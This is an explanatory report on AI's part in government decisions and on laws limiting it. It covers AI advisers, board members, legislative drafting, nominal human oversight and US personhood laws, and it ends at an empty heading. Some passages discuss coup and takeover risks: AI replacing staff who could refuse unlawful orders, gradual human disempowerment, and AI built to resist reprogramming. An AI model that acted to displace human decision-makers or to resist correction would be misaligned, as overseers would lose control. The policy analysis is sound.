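# Will governments limit AI's part in political decisions, and would the limits survive competition between states?

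## What AI participation in government means, and what a limit would cover

Governments have used computers to calculate taxes and pensions for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a wider range of official work, because current systems can read documents, answer questions in ordinary language, write legal text and recommend a course of action. Some governments now use these systems close to the centre of political power, where ministers, legislators and boards make binding decisions. Legislatures and courts have begun to reserve some of those decisions for humans. Here, a limit means any law, rule or settled norm that keeps AI out of a political office or government decision, or restricts its part in one.

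In October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency added an AI agent to a platform open to about 180,000 civil servants. The agent can carry out several tasks from a single instruction, such as writing the minutes of a meeting from a recording and translating them, according to UA.News' *Japan adds AI agent to platform for 180,000 civil servants*, which relays The Japan Times. In Kazakhstan, an AI model built on more than 800,000 legal acts helped parliament draft a bill with over 120 amendments, according to Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*. Officials can now give this work to AI systems, but neither report shows that the systems do it well.

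### Six roles, from drafting to office

A drafting tool is at the bottom of the scale, producing text that a human edits and then adopts or throws away. The Canadian province of Alberta used one for the first draft of its Whisky Act. According to Mondaq's *Distilled Law, Part 2*, the responsible minister, Dale Nally, thought the subject a suitable test because no lives depended on it, and officials and legislative counsel still handled review, revision and every level of approval. A first draft still has some influence, since it can carry in assumptions from the system's training data.

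An AI adviser supplies analysis or a recommendation to a human who decides. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, consulted one, Google's chatbot Gemini, in October 2026 during a dispute over whether the heads of two investigative bodies should attend Cabinet meetings. He posted its answer that keeping them out would contradict the law that places both bodies under the president. Opposition politicians then questioned Gemini themselves and published answers that supported the opposite conclusion. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) quotes Lee's office as insisting that he had checked facts about the law and had not asked AI how to govern. Gemini had no official position, but the United Arab Emirates has a more formal arrangement, with 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the matters before its Cabinet, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed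 bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*.

The next form of participation is a seat without a vote. A town council might list an AI system as a member, give it the papers for each meeting and hear its view on every item, but not let it vote. Its analysis might be identical to an adviser's, but the seat gives it a standing place in the procedure, so the councillors can no longer choose whether to consult it.

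A seat with a vote gives an AI system a share in the decision. Kazakhstan's state wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, put an AI system named SKAI on its board in October 2025 with full voting rights. By early January, SKAI had taken part in six meetings and voted in favour on practically every item, as the other directors did, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026).

Delegation means letting an AI system's output settle a matter without a human making their own decision on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, gives a hypothetical case from Australian administration: an agent raises a debt, refuses a benefit or cancels a licence, and nobody can show that any officer made the decision. Responsibility does not necessarily move with the authority. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, describes an arrangement in which the system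 had authority over a consequential decision while staff still had to explain it to customers. A benefits clerk could easily end up in the same position.

The top of the scale is the AI office-holder, a system that formally holds a public post or a vote. SKAI already fits that definition because it has a board vote. Albania's Diella is a fuller case because it has a post to itself, with the cabinet-level title of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

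This order ranks roles by formal power, which may not match real influence. Mondaq lists Diella's tasks as improving access to online public services and advancing the digitisation of documents. An adviser with no title would have much more influence than Diella if a president always followed its recommendations.

### Four kinds of limit

Eligibility rules restrict who may hold a post. For example, Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons (human beings, not companies) to sit on a board. In January 2026 the country's financial regulator confirmed that the rule binds all joint-stock companies, including those with state shareholders, as TASS reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*.

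Reserved decisions are decisions that a human must make by law. Some laws forbid only decisions that a machine makes with no human involved, while others require effective human oversight. A reservation can also cover only one outcome, such as refusal. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a system for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts the rule that the software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". This protects people from automatic refusal, but presumably not from a long wait if the software ranks them low.

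A ban on a particular tool or use, by contrast, applies no matter who formally makes the decision. A parliament might forbid officials to put Cabinet papers into a commercial chatbot, or forbid any use of AI in choosing judges. The remaining kind of limit is a pledge between states. Two nuclear powers could promise each other that a human will make any decision to launch. Such a pledge would depend on verification, which is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement.

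| Role | Eligibility rule | Reserved decision | Ban on a tool or use | Pledge between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | No | No | If the ban names drafting | Unlikely |
| AI adviser | No | No | If the ban names advice | Only if the pledge names advice |
| Seat without a vote | Only if the rule covers all members | No | If the ban names the body | Unlikely |
| Seat with a vote | Yes | Where the law reserves the matter under vote | If the ban names the body | Only if the pledge names the decision |
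| Delegation | No | Yes | If the ban names the task | If the pledge names the decision |
| AI office-holder | Yes | The title survives, the decision goes to a human | If the ban names the post's work | Only if the pledge names the post or decision |

Most of these limits do not apply to AI that only advises. Eligibility rules restrict who can hold a post, and reservations keep certain decisions for humans, but an adviser neither holds a post nor makes decisions. Governments often deliberately draw the line between advice and decisions. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it will not use AI for decisions that affect people or organisations without human oversight, and in the same passage says that AI supports its staff in their work, according to the copy kept by APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*.

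Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an agency uses AI to advise on decisions or to make them. According to *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), the Australian government's scheme for describing AI use has a single category, "decision making and administrative action", that covers both systems that make a recommendation to a human and systems that act without a human. An agency that reported only this category would not reveal which kind it used.

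A ban could in principle cover advice, but it would be hard to enforce against a head of government with a phone. A Korean journalist asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president was in control or merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, answered that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use". She emphasized that the institutions around the leader have to hold the leader's power to account, whatever the source of advice.

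### Three ways a limit can fail

Repeal is the most visible way to end a limit, because the legislature usually votes on it and leaves a public record. An agency can more easily withdraw a limit it has set for itself, since it can rewrite its own text. APS AI Tracker counted seven revisions of the Australian department's statement between November 2025 and August 2026. The undertaking on human oversight was still there after the last revision, though the department could have removed it.

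Non-enforcement means that a rule remains in force but nobody applies it. The Kazakh board rule came close to going unenforced. SKAI voted for months before the regulator gave its view, and it did so only because an association of minority shareholders had written to ask, according to TASS. Enforcing a rule of this kind requires somebody with a reason to complain and an authority willing to answer.

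Nominal human control is harder to see, because everyone appears to comply. A human signs, but in practice approves whatever the system proposes. For example, an official who must approve 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, without breaks. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, reading all 200 would take 50 hours, or a full day's work for just over six officials. The official could instead spend 15 minutes on each of 20 doubtful cases, but that would leave one minute for each of the other 180, and the official would have to know which cases were doubtful before reading them.

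An official's control over a decision depends on whether they could recognise a wrong recommendation and would then reject it. Neither a short review time nor a high approval rate proves that control is nominal. Two minutes may be enough for a routine licence renewal with a complete file, and officials will approve nearly everything if the system is nearly always right.

There is reason to expect that ability to wear down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests stop attending to what they approve. It also describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it, and the loss of skill that follows when people no longer do the work themselves. An official who has spent three years approving recommendations may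 be worse at spotting a bad one than on the first day. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on AI agents comes from software developers, so applying it to civil servants is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further, arguing that when a general-purpose system takes over the analysis itself, a human can verify the result only by repeating the analysis. On this view, any time a police force saves comes from relaxing oversight. The argument seems too strong for some tasks, since looking up a cited statute takes far less time than finding it. It is more convincing when the output is a judgement about a whole file, such as which of 40 suspects to investigate first.

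Whether nominal human control breaches a limit depends on the law's wording. A rule against "solely" automated decisions may be satisfied once a human is involved, however little that person does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts two European Union provisions on this point. The test in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, is whether a human was present in the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is stricter and requires effective oversight, which mere presence does not meet, but nobody has settled how effective that oversight must be.

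Agencies can take steps to make control more than nominal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making officials record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, keeping workloads low enough to give officials time to think, and auditing a sample of approvals. Green (2021), writing on government algorithms, proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works and win public approval. Nearly all of these measures take time or staff, which agencies buy the systems in large part to save.

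Human control can also become nominal at the top of government, even without a queue of files. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which politicians "ostensibly" make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the existing law is. This is a forecast, but it shows how far the adviser's role could expand without anybody breaking an eligibility rule or taking a reserved decision away from a human.

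### Adopting a limit and keeping it

Whether governments will adopt limits on AI's part in political decisions depends largely on domestic matters such as existing law, public opinion and politicians' own interests. Whether those limits will last when a rival has none is a separate question. To examine it, this report compares a restricting state, which keeps limits on AI in its political or military decisions, with an AI-augmented state, whose leaders and agencies rely heavily on AI advice or on delegating decisions to AI. Competitive pressure is the incentive to drop a limit because a rival has no such limit or may drop its own.

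Kulveit and colleagues expect that pressure to be strong. They argue that countries which rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation could be at a significant disadvantage against states willing to give AI more power. They give this as a reason to expect adoption but do not measure the disadvantage, which might be large in air defence and close to zero in a ministry of culture.

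Whether governments adopt a limit, and whether it survives competition between states, can depend on the limit. An eligibility rule may be easy to adopt and keep because a state gives up very little by barring AI from ministerial office if its ministers can still consult it. A state would give up more by banning delegation to AI in military or intelligence work, if AI turns out to decide faster or better there. Under competitive pressure, the state could then repeal the rule openly, or keep it but weaken it in practice by raising the number of recommendations each officer has to approve.

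## The arguments for and against keeping AI out of political decisions

A government that keeps AI out of a decision gives up any help it would have offered, so it needs a reason. People who want limits argue that citizens should be able to understand how their government works, that somebody must answer for its mistakes, and that a ruler who no longer needs other people's cooperation is dangerous. Opponents expect AI to bring better analysis, less corruption and a more capable state. These arguments show which limits a legislature could justify, and a good reason to bar AI from office may not justify barring it from giving advice. They don't settle which limits will pass, since legislatures often ignore good arguments and act on bad ones.

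### Whether citizens can understand the decision

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses the word "algocracy" for a system in which computer algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape what people in the system can do. He does not mean machines that seize power, and an algocracy can keep human supervisors. In tax enforcement, for example, software might pick people to audit only when an official asks. It might instead sort through data constantly and issue recommendations, or even court summonses, for officials to carry out or ignore. Danaher's argument covers both, along with systems that need no officials at all:

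1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems leaves less room for either.
3. Reliance on these systems therefore threatens legitimacy.

Somebody who cares only about results would reject the opening premise and accept an opaque tax system if it caught more evaders. Danaher thinks results matter, but that how a procedure treats people matters too, because otherwise a court could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever cruelty made its verdicts more accurate. He adapts the philosopher David Estlund's argument against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best, by replacing the experts with software. Estlund holds that even if one group reliably made better decisions, its rule would be legitimate only if the group could justify it in terms that everyone else could follow.

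Danaher shows how algorithms shrink people's role by describing an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each new item to whichever shelf has room. Unrelated products end up side by side, so workers cannot find anything without the software. They know what the system is for but cannot follow how it works. Danaher worries that public administration will gradually go the same way, through a series of systems that each seem easy to accept. A government could in principle insist on systems that people understand, but companies and agencies keep algorithms secret, and machine-learning systems develop rules that even their programmers cannot always explain. Agencies also build new systems on top of old ones until hardly anybody understands the whole.

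Danaher argues that a state which treats people as equals must let them examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, though not every line of code. On his view, it isn't enough for citizens to know that a tax algorithm looks for likely evaders. He has more trouble with the objection that citizens already depend on experts to explain government to them. He calls this dependence a compromise that we should probably overcome if we can, and worries that data-mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. But that makes opacity a matter of degree, and a Cabinet that meets in private is fairly opaque too. Current language models differ from the systems Danaher had in mind because they can give reasons for a recommendation in ordinary language. But those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation, so a fluent explanation could give citizens false confidence.

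Danaher's argument applies to advice as well as delegation, because a minister's signature does not help citizens understand a recommendation that the minister cannot explain. The argument gives less support to a ban on AI in office, because an AI office-holder that applied a short, published formula would be easier to understand than a human minister who followed an opaque adviser.

Danaher does not want governments to dismantle these systems. He thinks they may produce better and perhaps fairer decisions. He cites Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though he notes that programmers can build the same bias into software. He also doubts that human review would solve the problem, because reviewers may be unable to understand the system, and if specialists can, everyone else has to trust them. His premises seem to support a rule that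 governments use only systems people can interpret, but he expects commercial and government interests to resist such a rule, partly because interpretable systems may perform worse. Surveys could test whether citizens would accept opaque decisions in return for better results.

### Who answers for a mistake

The accountability argument is that anyone who exercises public power should face consequences for how they use it. Voters can remove a minister, and a court can punish one who takes bribes. Neither sanction would have much effect on a machine, so on this view a machine should not hold that power.

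A minister who expects to lose her seat over a scandal has a reason to prevent it. The prospect of being switched off gives an AI system no comparable incentive, even though a government can probably switch one off more easily than a prime minister can sack a rival.

Voters could instead punish whoever installed the system. If an agency's software wrongly refuses 5,000 pensions, the minister who bought it can lose the next election. This makes the minister answerable for the choice of system, but since the minister never saw the individual files, it does little for a single pensioner who needs somebody to explain and reverse the refusal.

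Democracies also give power to people whom voters cannot remove, such as judges in many countries. But judges publish their reasons, and higher courts can overturn their decisions. An agency could likewise publish reasons for an AI system's decisions and name an official to hear appeals. The accountability argument therefore supports requiring such an official more clearly than it supports banning delegation completely. The argument is stronger against letting AI systems hold office, because there would be no human in the post to remove.

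This argument may also apply to AI that only advises, even though a human still decides. Carl Shulman, who studies the possible effects of advanced AI, described two incentives to follow such advice in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Politicians could cite the advice to deflect blame for controversial decisions, which he sees as an advantage. He also expects voters to judge a leader harshly for rejecting advice that everyone knew about if things then go wrong. Together, these incentives would push a cautious politician to follow the system nearly every time.

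That would help if the advice were nearly always right, the situation Shulman has in mind, but it would also leave humans in control in name only. A legislature could weaken the incentive without banning AI advice by making officials who follow an AI recommendation as liable as those who act alone.

### Who could refuse an order

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that replacing officials and soldiers with AI removes people who could refuse an order. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to guard the buildings and officials to process the paperwork. Any of them might refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If AI systems do this work and obey whoever controls them, the president needs far fewer people to agree.

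Suppose an unlawful order needs 300 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, that chance rises to about 82%. Real soldiers and officials do not act independently, since they watch what their colleagues do, so these figures only illustrate why the number of people involved matters.

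Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, applies the same reasoning to current policy in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. The paper concentrates on the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement, where governments have exclusive powers. It argues that other checks are unlikely to make up for the loss of staff who would object to abuses. AI companies often sign contracts that require them to keep no data, which makes it hard for them to police how a government uses their systems, and legislatures often lack the access and capacity to investigate. The loss could do damage well before a coup, because those staff would also have objected to smaller abuses. This danger is more deliberate than the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

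Developers could try to build systems that refuse unlawful orders. Shulman favours this because he thinks that if there were thousands or millions of robots per person, keeping AI out of the armed forces would be close to disarmament. Soldiers already have a duty to reject illegal orders, and he wants AI systems to be able to do the same and to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Under his proposal, rival parties would audit the systems together, and changing the systems' rules would require broad agreement, perhaps a supermajority. He compares this to election bodies that must include representatives of both parties.

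People may disagree about which orders are lawful. Shulman mentions constitutional crises in Latin America in which a president and a congress opposed each other, the supreme court backed one of them or split, and the military ended up choosing a side. An AI system built to refuse unlawful orders would also have to choose, so the safeguard would give a highly political decision to the system or whoever wrote its rules. Human soldiers face the same problem, but with AI a few programmers could settle in advance how every system would respond.

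The coup argument strongly supports limits on delegation to AI in the army, police and intelligence services. It gives little support to a ban on AI ministers, since a digital minister for public services commands no troops. It also doesn't apply to most AI advice, although a leader with exclusive access to a much better adviser would gain power over everyone else in government. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) warns of a similar imbalance within the US government, where bodies that use AI well could take on more responsibility while others fall behind, without anybody intending to subvert the system. Giving legislatures, courts and inspectors comparable tools would address the imbalance more directly than banning advice.

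### Better analysis

Shulman argues that much of government is intellectual work, so cheap and reliable analysis from AI advisers would improve it at every level. His main example is COVID-19, which he says caused more than $10 trillion in damage. He thinks spending $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. That spending would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of such a pandemic by one percentage point.

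Shulman argues that AI advisers could have helped governments during the pandemic. They could have told senior Chinese officials what was happening in Wuhan when local officials had reasons to play it down. In the United States, they could have warned leaders about the damage when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention delayed its own test and kept others from testing. They could also have shown that paying much more for faster vaccines would save lives and money. Shulman accepts that these examples benefit from hindsight and that human experts argued for some of the same measures at the time. But he thinks that leaders often could not tell which experts to believe, and lacked enough trusted people to carry out a policy.

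His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that some political questions may be unanswerable however intelligent the adviser. Shulman replied that some people already forecast political events better than others, which suggests there is something to learn. Wiblin also pointed out that an opposition party could ask its own AI how to slow down a vaccine before an election. Shulman answered that this tactic works only if voters blame the wrong people, and that even 5% of voters could change the incentives if they consulted honest AI and switched sides based on what it told them. This seems optimistic, because he also says that people like reading news that confirms their opinions. He thinks AI could make public understanding much better or much worse, though he expects it to improve.

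Shulman considers trust critical to his proposal. If a politician asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and its answer favours OpenAI, the politician has good reason to be suspicious. Shulman proposes that rival parties train or audit their own models for predictive accuracy, and use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find out what it represents as true. If models from opposing parties then agreed, a voter with no technical knowledge would have some reason to believe them. Ordinary chatbots can fall far short of this. In the Korean dispute over Cabinet attendance, both sides got answers from Gemini that suited them.

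This argument counts against banning AI advice but doesn't support letting AI hold office. Its implications for delegating decisions to AI are less clear, because Shulman imagines local officials who "just follow the truthful, honest AI", and if they do that, it makes little difference whether the law calls the system an adviser.

### Less corruption, and software delegates for citizens

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, would use software to help citizens take part in lawmaking directly. In his TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he describes elected representatives as a bottleneck, because anyone who wants to capture a democracy can capture them or the way people choose them. Citizens could avoid this by voting on every bill themselves, but he calls that idea naive. His alternative, according to the website *Augmented Democracy*, is a "digital twin",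 a software agent that would help each person take part in a large number of decisions. In the most ambitious version, the agent would learn its owner's preferences and vote on the owner's behalf.

Bribing one representative can change a whole district's vote, while tampering with one citizen's agent would change only one vote. CCCB Lab's *Augmented Democracy*, an article featuring Hidalgo, suggests more broadly that new technology could help governments avoid corruption and malpractice. But if one company supplied the model behind ten million agents, capturing that company would be more valuable than capturing any politician. Vaintrob raises the same concern about government systems, warning that whoever controls them could build in behaviour that is very hard to change later. Several independent suppliers and public audits would reduce the danger, although citizens would still have to trust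 the auditors.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested whether software could predict what citizens want in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*. They asked Brazilians about policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, trained language models on some of the answers and had them predict the rest. The models predicted individual choices more accurately than a "bundle rule", which assumes that a citizen always supports the proposals of one candidate. This shows that the models learned something beyond party loyalty, but not that they were accurate enough to cast a binding vote or could predict how a person's opinion would change after a debate.

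Danaher considers whether personal AI assistants could help citizens understand algorithmic government, and his doubts also apply to Hidalgo's digital twins. Most people could not build their own assistant, so they would depend on experts or companies. They might also defer to the assistant. Danaher cites evidence from chess teams that paired a human with a computer, where strong players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often. Digital twins might therefore increase the number of votes cast in citizens' names while reducing how much citizens think about those votes.

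Unlike Shulman's advisers, voting agents require humans to delegate a legislature's central task, voting, to AI. A law that reserved legislative votes for humans would rule them out. The agents could still advise a representative on how constituents would probably answer, but that would leave in place the bottleneck Hidalgo wants to remove.

### A more capable state

Vaintrob, writing for Forethought, argues that the US government is taking a risk by adopting AI slowly. She expects regulators without comparable tools to lose track of companies that use AI to act faster. Officials with little technical expertise would also depend more on the companies they oversee. If agencies delay, a crisis might later push them to install AI with little time to test it. In case the federal government becomes largely ineffective, a scenario she calls "state capacity collapse", she recommends preparing private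 or foreign substitutes for some of its key functions.

Her evidence that government lagged behind was partly indirect. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which suggested that civilian agencies were especially slow. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had accelerated in recent years but was still concentrated in a few large agencies. This acceleration makes it seem less likely that government will never adopt AI, but it does not show that government is catching up, since companies may have sped up as well.

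Vaintrob warns that automated military processes could escalate a conflict, and that other countries might see American adoption of AI as a threat and speed up their own. She therefore wants more testing in high-stakes areas and clear "red lines" between appropriate and unsafe uses. Her argument for faster adoption is compatible with limits, provided they leave room for the uses she has in mind. These include monitoring compliance with export controls, looking for signs of market manipulation and checking whether a proposed law conflicts with existing ones. A ban on AI ministers would allow all of these uses, but a ban on AI advice would rule out most of them. Under a ban on delegation, software could still flag a suspicious trade for an investigator but could not impose a fine.

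In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of two dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match humans at most intellectual work. It could make the state too powerful by improving surveillance and control, or too weak as private groups with AI outgrow it. A limit against one danger could worsen the other. If a legislature stopped its agencies from using AI to watch citizens, the agencies might also lose the ability to watch companies.

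The conflict is smaller if the legislature limits particular powers and leaves other uses of AI alone. An export-control office could rely heavily on AI without making a coup much easier, but replacing most police officers with AI would make one easier even if the rest of government used none. Some systems are harder to classify. Tax software that finds evaders could also find something to investigate about each of a president's critics, which is a good reason to let it suggest investigations but require a human to open them.

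Even a well-chosen limit has to be practical. Vaintrob expects agencies to drop burdensome safeguards when they lack the capacity to comply, particularly in a crisis. Requiring a human to decide on every arrest would add little to what police already do. But a tax agency would need far more staff if a human had to reread every document behind every letter, and under pressure it would probably abandon the rule early.

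## What existing laws forbid and what they allow

Very few laws deal with AI and public office together. Four US states have denied AI legal personhood, the ability to hold legal rights and duties as humans and companies do. European laws mostly don't address personhood, but they require a human to make certain decisions about individuals. Hardly any of these laws stop a minister from taking advice from AI. The laws that keep AI systems off the ballot are mostly older election laws written without AI in mind.

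### Personhood laws in the United States

Idaho passed the first of the four laws in 2022. Under its main sentence, AI, animals, objects and parts of the natural environment "shall not be granted personhood" in the state, according to Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023). A second sentence protects companies and municipalities that the state already recognised. The law is in the Idaho Code's chapter on who can be a party to a lawsuit. AI was not the law's main concern. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels with robot sex workers, according to the law review article *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026).

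North Dakota's 2023 law is more closely connected to fears about government. Its sponsor, the Republican state representative Cole Christensen, said he introduced it because groups like the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, were pushing to "phase out Congress, phase out the state legislatures" and leave the courts with no authority. He predicted that people would have no freedom in 10 to 20 years if nobody stopped these groups. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) attributed the law to fears that digital systems would replace human government, and treated those fears as a conspiracy theory.

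The papers from the hearings suggest that this was one motive among several. Christensen's written testimony of January 2023, in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), does not mention AI replacing legislatures. He describes reading a WEF article about legal personhood for nature and then finding rivers that already had it. He also quotes an argument that a legislature could allow AI to count as an inventor. Among other supporters, one feared machines would come to want human rights, an engineer thought the builder of a harmful AI system might escape the consequences, and a lobby group, North Dakota Family Alliance Legislative Action, mentioned a man who had married his computer. Bloomberg Law published Christensen's remarks about legislatures five months after the law took effect, so they are better evidence of his own thinking than of why his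 colleagues voted for it.

The bill also became narrower during its passage. An earlier version from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly placed an individual's rights above those of AI, animals, corporations and governmental entities, and barred all of them from receiving personhood, with an exception for existing companies and municipalities. A Senate committee replaced this with a definition of "person" for the state's code, which covers individuals, organisations and government bodies but excludes AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. The House approved the final version by 85 votes to 5, according to LegiScan's *ND HB1361* (2023). The law contains no provisions on legislatures, courts or public office, although its sponsor feared the end of legislatures.

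A 2024 Utah law bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects (Utah Legislature, *Legal personhood restricted*, 2024). "Governmental entity" covers courts, the Legislature, local legislative bodies and any other state or local body that can judge cases or make rules (Counsel Stack, *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101*, 2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has asked a court to strike the law down, arguing that it is vague and unconstitutional (*Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, 2025).

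Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The Senate passed it by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The sponsors did have public office in mind. In *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), a statement by Tennessee House Republicans, they cited attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems as candidates, companies that had appointed robots as chief executives, and suicides linked to AI companions.

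Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. The sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. He said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The bill then stalled in the state Senate. Maynard told High Plains Public Radio, in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), that many other bills had also stalled and that he would look for ways to revive some of his ideas.

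AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026), a critical commentary, counts bills to deny AI legal personhood in 12 states since 2022 and laws in four of them. The laws passed by large majorities, but this is weak evidence that legislators would restrict what governments do with AI. AI had no legal personhood to begin with, so passing the laws meant giving up almost nothing, and many supporters cared more about rivers, animals or religious doctrine than about AI. AI Frontiers expects the laws mainly to constrain judges, who can develop the law through their rulings in common-law systems and might otherwise have recognised an AI system as a person one day.

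The Regulatory Review objects that laws of this kind close the question permanently, because none has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. That seems too strong, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. Repeal might be easy if the public came to want AI systems to have some legal status, but somebody would have to start the process, and legislators may see little reward in defending the rights of machines.

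### Whether personhood laws reach public office

None of the four laws names a public office, but the definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee could still have an indirect effect. If a statute in either state allows "a person" to sit on a licensing board, for example, opponents of an AI member would have a good argument that the definition excludes it. Utah's law is harder to apply. It defines "legal personhood" as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of another kind of person. If a city council gave an AI system a vote, the system would have something that normally only human members have, but a court might not regard one vote as legal personhood.

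Ohio's House Bill 469 comes closer to an eligibility rule. Besides denying personhood and declaring AI systems "nonsentient", it bars them from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a "corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", according to the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. Any such appointment would be void. The list reads like a rule for businesses, and courts often interpret general words at the end of a list, such as "other legal entity", in light of the specific words before them. But Ohio cities are municipal corporations, so a resident who objected to an AI city manager could argue that the bill covers the post, and the text does not clearly settle the matter.

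The same bill could also affect AI advisers. It would require owners to keep proper oversight of any AI system whose outputs "or recommendations" could affect human welfare, property or public safety. Its definition of an owner includes any legally recognised entity that deploys a system, which might cover a public agency. An owner or user would also be responsible for harm from a recommendation. AI advice would remain legal, but following it carelessly would be risky, much as it would be under the liability rule that could counter a politician's incentive to use AI advice to avoid blame.

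Ohio's bill had two hearings in the autumn of 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025), and has not left committee. Missouri's House Bill 1769 has nearly the same list of prohibitions. Its official summary, in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, includes the ban on AI serving as a company officer, director or manager and again does not mention public office. AI Frontiers did not list Missouri among the states that had enacted such a law by September 2026. So the bills with the clearest limits on which posts AI may hold have not passed, and they concern companies more than governments.

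Wyoming officials dealt with an AI candidacy under ordinary election law in 2024, when Victor Miller, a Cheyenne resident, tried to run for mayor through VIC, a chatbot persona. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, argued that a candidate must be a "qualified elector", which requires a real person, according to the Powell Tribune's *Can voters elect an AI for mayor*. The city clerk, Kristina Jones, disagreed and said VIC could take part, according to Wolfson's *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK* (2024). Laramie County put Miller himself on the ballot, and he lost. The county explained in *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) that he had filed as a registered voter and that no AI candidate was running.

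Miller tried again in 2026, for the United States Senate. Gray's office rejected the application because the name on it broke the ballot rules, and asked Miller to confirm that he was a qualified elector and not a bot. On May 29 a federal court refused to temporarily block the rejection, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026). Miller then amended his complaint and continued the case, Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026) reported. The court's refusal was not a final ruling on whether AI can hold office, but an AI senator would also face the US Constitution's requirements that a senator be at least 30 years old and have been a citizen for nine years.

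Age, citizenship and voter registration requirements probably exclude AI from most elected posts in most countries. They are less reliable for appointed posts, where the law may set few qualifications or leave the choice to a prime minister. The dispute over whether Albania's constitution permits Diella, for example, arose from an appointment. These requirements also don't stop officials from taking advice from AI. If Miller had won the mayoral race under his own name and then followed VIC on every decision, he would still have met the requirement to be a qualified elector.

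Some newer proposals deal with other ways to take part in politics. A Minnesota bill would ask voters to amend the state constitution to deny free-speech rights to AI agents, and critics say it could also restrict people who use AI to write (Bomboy, 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*). A California bill concerns the meaning of "person" and "member of the public" in the state's laws on open meetings and public records (BillTrack50, 2026). These questions could matter sooner than whether AI can hold office, because software agents could flood a council meeting with comments or records requests without holding office themselves.

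### Decisions about individuals

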